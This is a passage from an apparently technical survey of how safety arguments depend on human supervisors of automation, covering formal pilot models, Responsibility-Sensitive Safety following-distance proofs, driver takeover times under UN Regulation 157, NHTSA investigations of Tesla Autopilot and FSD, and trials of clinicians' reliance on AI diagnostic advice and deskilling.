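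The team fitted the models to one session and tested them on another, with a 30-second rest between sessions. The largest error in predicting any participant's trust was smaller with a model fitted to each person than with a single model for everyone, and smaller still with the pessimistic and optimistic group models. Williams and colleagues attribute the group models' advantage over the individual ones to people responding differently in the two sessions, so that the individual models had fitted details that did not last. A proof about a particular pilot would face the same difficulty, since the pilot's behaviour may change within one flight. It would also have to account for what the pilot does, which depends on more than trust, as trials with doctors using AI advice illustrate.

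### What a crude model is good for

All this work relies on models of people, which are only as good as the data behind them. The scripted pilot represents nobody in particular, and the learned driver is a copy of a simulation. Wang and Pinto point out that researchers have no agreed definition even of workload, and that different ways of measuring it often give conflicting results. An engineer cannot use such a model to show that a system is safe without separate evidence for the model, because the theorem applies only if the pilot's contract holds for every pilot on every flight.

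Finding faults requires much less, because a single behaviour that a real person might show is enough to reveal one. Rushby makes this distinction when he calls his method refutation rather than verification. The cockpit counterexample requires only that pilots sometimes fail to respond, which the radar records of TCAS make hard to dispute. An estimate of how often they fail to respond would affect how much an engineer should worry about the counterexample, but it could not remove it.

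Rushby adds that, in hardware design, searching a simplified model completely tends to find more problems than testing part of the real system. His example offers some support, since Murφ found a fault in the repaired autopilot that Leveson and Palmer had not reported, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. The cockpit assistant offers weaker evidence, because once someone has written down that it changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, anyone can see without a tool what happens when the pilot says nothing. The tool becomes more useful as the number of contracts grows and they interact more.

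Crude models also produce failures that would never happen, because they allow behaviour that no real person would show. One remedy is to check each suspicious sequence in a more detailed simulation, as Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) did in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to look for automation surprises early in design. Another is to test whether the detail matters. In the driving study, engineers could replace the learned driver model with one that can choose any acceleration at any moment. If the controller's braking still prevented a collision, the safety result would not depend on the driver model, which would affect only how often the controller has to intervene.

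A more serious limit is that analysts find only the dependences they think to test. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested a silent pilot, but not one who answers late or one who accepts a wrong alert because of automation bias. The requirement would still hold for a pilot who agrees with every alert, because agreement always satisfies the pilot's contract and moves the aircraft to a sensor that the assistant classifies as reliable. To expose the danger of accepting a wrong alert, the model would need a variable for the aircraft's true position and a requirement that compares it with the reading of the sensor in use.

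## Cars that rely on a driver to take over

Carmakers also rely on people to back up their automation, but unlike the cockpit assistant's pilot, these drivers have no special training. On the usual scale, SAE International's Levels 0 to 5, the two middle levels depend on the driver in different ways. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct mistakes without waiting for a warning. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take back control when the car signals.

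For Level 2, the response model $H$ in $E, H, S \vdash R$ is "the driver notices every hazard the system misses, in time to act". For Level 3, it is the much weaker assumption that "the driver responds to a request within a given number of seconds". Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2. As of April 2026, the only Level 3 system on sale to American consumers was Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which works on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

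### A following distance with a proof

Engineers cannot easily show by test driving that such a car is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and argues that society would want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count. Shorter tests prove little, because a car that causes one fatal accident per million hours on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

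The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead. It turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into mathematics. The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The gap must then be at least

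$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than $a$, and then it brakes at no less than $b_r$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Because the rear car may brake more gently than the front one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing where they stop is enough.

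Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with $a = 2$, $b_r = 6$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Rear car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 80 m | 56 m | 39 m |
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 91 m | 56 m | 82 m |
| 5 s | 175 m | 133 m | 56 m | 252 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below $d_{\min}$. The rear car must then start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction over the journey. Each dangerous period begins with a gap just large enough to stop in, so it ends without a collision, and the next one also begins from a safe gap. The car can apply the rule to each neighbouring car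 separately and obey the strictest limit.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified formal versions of the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes the theory as more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than an account of how to drive safely. The rule does not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a neural network could drive while a runtime monitor enforces the gap.

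The guarantee needs several premises:

- The front car does not brake harder than $b_f$ or reverse.
- The rear car responds within $\rho$ and can brake at $b_r$ on the road surface it is on.
- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds.

The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how hard other drivers brake. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap grows from 39 metres to 50. Assuming that it could stop instantly would require 95 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values. They also accept that no rule can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. The theorem guarantees only that a car obeying RSS does not cause a crash.

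The formula also shows that a provably safe gap for an automated car can be too short for the driver supervising it. An automated car that responds in half a second can safely follow at 39 metres. If its software misses the front car's emergency stop and the car holds its speed, the driver must start braking within 0.7 seconds to avoid a crash. If the driver never brakes, the cars collide after about 3 seconds.

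### Why the proof stops at the cameras

The formula takes the gap and the speeds as given, but a car estimates them from cameras and other sensors, often with a neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors, and the theorem concerns planning.

A proof covering the cameras would require a specification such as "whenever a pedestrian is within 80 metres, the network reports one, with its position correct to within a metre". Small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft take inputs such as distance and bearing, so the specification can state exactly which inputs count as "an intruder straight ahead". A camera network takes hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and checking the pedestrian specification would require defining the set of all images that a scene with a pedestrian could produce. That set would have to include someone pushing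 a bicycle, a child half hidden by a parked car and a person in a costume at dusk, but exclude a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. "Lane" is hard to define for the same reason, because roads can have worn paint, old markings under new ones and rows of cones at roadworks.

Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary. Faster verifiers do not solve this perception specification problem, because they need a specification before they can start. Verifiers can already prove properties of a network under small changes to a single photograph, but those proofs do not define a pedestrian.

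Engineers instead test the network statistically, by counting how often it disagrees with human labels of recorded scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect any object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. Two subsystems that each miss something once in 30,000 hours would both miss it about once in a billion hours. That figure assumes the subsystems fail independently, but conditions such as fog can degrade several sensors at once.

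They also judge a sensing error by its effect on driving, so mistaking a van for a lorry matters less than missing the van. This simplifies the specification because the network no longer has to classify everything correctly, but someone must still establish whether an object is there. If the software never reports the car ahead, RSS has no gap to compare with $d_{\min}$ and does not limit the speed.

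### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers mainly in driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else, then signals the participant to take over, and the researchers time the response. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times in the individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20, and averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

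A limit on response time has to cover slow drivers too. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator, asking them to take over when there was no emergency. The median response time was 4.6 seconds when participants had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had one, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Some of the slowest may have taken their time because nothing was urgent, but a proof that assumed a 10-second limit would still not cover them.

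Drivers also need time to steer well after they take hold of the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) had the automation in a simulator switch off either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. People in a simulator know that something will happen soon, so they probably do better than a driver who has used the system uneventfully for a year. All of these times are measured from a request or a switch-off, and a Level 2 driver may get neither.

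### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

Rules for Level 3 cars have to set a response time for the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe stopping place may exceed 60 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

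When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds and keep driving throughout. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which stops it with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

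For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop on its own before reaching it. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the target limit for this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres, so the demand has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

The system must deal with sudden hazards itself. For a car cutting in, the regulation specifies when the automated car must avoid a collision. If $v$ is the speed difference between the two cars, this applies when the time to collision exceeds

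$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \ \text{seconds}$$

The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the system must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than 1.2 seconds before a collision, if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The same text requires a gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. Under the RSS formula, with the braking and acceleration limits used above, this gap would be safe for a response time of up to about 0.9 seconds.

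The regulation also shows a way to work around the lack of a perception specification, by defining a pedestrian test in terms of movement. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at no more than 5 km/h, with an expected impact point within 0.2 metres of the car's centre line. The definition doesn't describe what a pedestrian looks like, so evidence about recognition has to come from tests.

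Because the car stops by itself, its safety no longer depends on the driver responding, but a driver who responds badly, for example by grabbing the wheel and steering too hard, can still cause a crash. During a transition demand, the system may hand over control when the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive, which does not rule out the unsteady steering that Merat's group measured. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that cannot reach the hard shoulder may stop in its own lane and rely on the drivers behind to notice it.

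### What driver monitoring measures

A car under Regulation 157 must continually check whether the driver could take over. It counts the driver as available if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a manufacturer uses the full time allowed at each step, the car could take 55 seconds to start stopping after the driver falls asleep. This delay is acceptable only because the system is meant to drive safely in the meantime.

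The regulation uses a separate attentiveness test to decide whether the driver can override the system by steering. The driver passes if their eyes are mainly on the road, their eyes are on the mirrors, or their head movements are mainly directed at driving. These signs are better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel, but a person can look at the road while thinking of something else, or see a stationary lorry and assume the car has detected it too. A camera can measure where the driver is looking, but not whether they have recognised the hazard or know whether they or the car should deal with it.

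Detecting a driver's hands on the wheel does not ensure that the driver will act to avoid a crash. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that the emergency crews were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of these cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all.

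Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Owners have reportedly fooled it with plastic doll heads. A proof that assumes the driver is attentive whenever the monitor raises no alarm would have to rule out all of these cases.

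### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA's investigations provide the fullest record of how drivers behave with a Level 2 system in ordinary use. The one that led to a recall in 2023 began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes and covered about 765,000 cars. It grew into a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

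- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on wet surfaces.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, with 14 deaths.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an engaged driver would have had the hazard in view in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work this out. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those 59. A car travelling at 30 metres per second is 150 metres from a stationary obstacle five seconds before impact. It needs 75 metres to stop at 6 metres per second squared, so the driver has 2.5 seconds to start braking. In the 135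 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks before they crashed. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and called Tesla an outlier among the makers it compared. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the competing systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed automatically. NHTSA thought that Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

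The accidental switch-offs are a case of mode confusion, like the confusion over the autopilot's capture function. The driver's hand movement cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Regulation 157 prohibits this design for Level 3 cars by requiring that no other function automatically take over continuous control of speed or steering when the system switches off.

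Inattention was common enough among the drivers in these crashes to make "the driver supervises constantly" an unsafe assumption. The figures can't be used to estimate how often drivers fail, because NHTSA selected the crashes, and drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time are mostly missing from them. They also can't be used to tell whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbags.

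### The recall and Tesla's reply

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost all by software update. Tesla wrote in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. According to Digital Trends, Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, made the steering function easier to switch on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

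When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in the same three groups after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.

Tesla generally defends itself by saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, as Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. These warnings bear on who is to blame, but they do not show that drivers follow them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also weakened the message. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to Digital Trends, although texting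 at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and set damages of about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

### When the system does not know that it cannot see

NHTSA's later investigations concern FSD, which also handles city streets.

| Opened | Subject | Cars covered | Cases |
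|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | FSD in poor visibility | 2.4 million | 4 crashes |
| October 2025 | FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.9 million | 58 reports, 62 by December |
| March 2026 | FSD in poor visibility, upgraded to an engineering analysis | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal |

The visibility cases involve weaknesses in both perception and supervision. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. To compensate, the company added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, this software did not detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected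 it.

A driver can compensate for a known blind spot only if something reveals it. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. It asked how much time passes between the first sign of an obscured view, the system's recognition of it and the alert to the driver. An engineer would need those intervals to turn a warning into a contract with a time limit.

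Tesla began updating the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in 3 of the 9 crashes. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal removes the effect of glare. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, and believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

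The investigation was still open in late 2026. In October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though Digital Trends noted that nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes using federal filings, but redactions in those filings limit what the public can learn.

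### Rules for supervised and driverless cars

US regulators mostly act after cars are on the road, by investigating crashes and requiring recalls. Countries that apply the UN regulations approve a type of car before it is sold. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has covered supervised systems since September 2024. The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's FSD (Supervised) provisional approval in April 2026. Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany now supports EU-wide approval, and Digital Trends expects a vote in December 2026 at the earliest.

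On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which do not cover assisted systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will need audited safety management, continuous monitoring of cars in use and on-board data recording. The automated system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under these rules the safety argument no longer depends on a driver, but manufacturers still have to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the car recognises what is in front of it.

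## Clinicians who check AI advice

Medical researchers can measure how often a supervisor catches an error, which NHTSA's crash records cannot show. They give a clinician a written description of a patient whose diagnosis they know, add AI advice that they know to be right or wrong, and count the correct answers. These trials measure the response model $H$ fairly directly, although a written case lacks the interruptions and consequences of a real one.

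### Following wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known of these trials and predates today's language models. It tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. In six of the nine cases they also saw an AI model's predictions. These came from a standard model in three cases and from a systematically biased one, which erred consistently in the same way, in the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

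Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. Without explanations, the loss from biased advice was about four times the gain from sound advice. At that ratio, the AI does more harm than good once more than about a fifth of its advice is biased.

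Later trials tested language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that GPT-4 performed strongly on its own in the same trial.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9%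 for the others. The gap was 14 points after adjustment, or about 28 points per flawed case if the errors lowered scores only on those three cases.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product would probably be wrong less often, and nobody knows whether readers would then check it more or less carefully.

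### Measuring trust calibration

Overall accuracy does not reveal whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that do, each limited to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right:

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

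$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A perfectly calibrated user scores 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured AI reliance and self-reliance with CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, rated whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. AI reliance was 64.3% and self-reliance was 64.6%.

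The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did on the questions that CORA got wrong.

| Physicians' accuracy | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) | All 736 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% | 71% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% | 83% |

The 52% reflects the dependence that Strigini and colleagues described, since questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians. Seeing a wrong answer lowered this to 34%, which is the figure to use in a safety estimate.

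Someone who accepted every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, more than the physicians achieved with its help. The physicians' final answers were correct in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but incorrect in 67 cases where it was right. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the best models of 2026. A better model would make fewer errors, but the study cannot show what share of those errors physicians would catch.

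When physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These are small numbers, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously.

Another approach is to estimate the user's trust and the AI's trustworthiness as two numbers and to act when the gap between them grows too large. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built this into a chatbot and tried it in fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and law. The estimate for the AI started from a general benchmark score, which may be a poor guide to the task at hand. The design called for explanations when users trusted the AI too much, but in six such cases the chatbot corrected its answer instead,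 and the gap narrowed in all six.

### Attempts to improve it

Explanations have not helped much in other trials either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

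Training and warnings have a poor record too. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training before the planted errors misled them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review that found automation bias in experts as well as novices and found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got better results with a confidence display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with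 the display scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have made the display look more effective than it is, because the researchers wrote them and the rating models had no particular reason to share them. Models often share the errors they make themselves, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. A wrong answer that all the models agree on could get a green light, and a doctor who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to question it.

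Designers have also tried giving less direct advice, so that clinicians have to reason for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians, using a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. In the records of 6,928 past patients, the system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, so the researchers used complex cases in the trial. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand.

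| Form of advice | Optimal if physicians always followed it | Optimal choices they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

The single recommendation, the most direct form of advice, gave the best results. It was significantly better than showing options to avoid, but no form of advice differed significantly from having none. Physicians chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided colleagues did whether it was good or bad, a sign of over-reliance. But when the recommendation was poor, they also tended to pick a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more or less of a drug or fluid, and those choices were much more often optimal. Some physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think about the patient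 again.

This result complicates the usual measures of calibration, which count a person as either following the advice or rejecting it. The physicians improved on bad advice without fully following or rejecting it. The result also depends on the experts' scores, because the measure requires a settled right answer, a limitation that Benk and Sokol point out. Yet unaided physicians chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case.

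The remaining idea is to have people record a judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in 2021 with 199 people recruited online, who made decisions about the nutrients in meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. There is less evidence from clinicians. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. No group saw CORA's answer first, so answering first may still have helped. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

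### Whether skill survives

These trials measure clinicians over an hour or so. Bainbridge was concerned about operators who have worked with automation for years, and colonoscopy provides some of the few clinical measurements of such people. An endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

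Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

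Critics doubt that the AI caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so a heavier workload might explain it. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. Detection fell most at the centres that had started highest, as would tend to happen by chance alone. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than unaided doctors had achieved before. Either the doctors had become less attentive in general, or the patients or the pace had changed.

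A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured skill by counting the examinations in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
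|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only in the inexperienced group. Three members of that group did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in the group. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things.

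Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss matters for a safety argument that relies on doctors to cope when the AI fails, because a doctor whose AI suddenly stops working will have used it recently, as the Polish doctors had.

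Gan and Gan explain why a better AI could make this problem worse. In their model, an organisation pays to keep its staff skilled at finding errors. While the automated checker works well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs invests less in that skill, knowing that its staff will become less skilled. In their numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% and 21.5%, respectively.

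Staff can compensate in part by raising more alarms. The model uses signal detection theory, which treats each case as giving the reviewer a noisy score and assumes that the reviewer objects when the score passes a cut-off. The share of errors detected is

$$\Phi(d' - c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from sound work, and $c$ is the cut-off. The 21.5% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.86 with a cut-off of 1.64, at which the reviewer objects to 5% of sound cases. Lowering the cut-off to 0.84 raises those false alarms to 20% and detection to 50.6%, with no change in skill.

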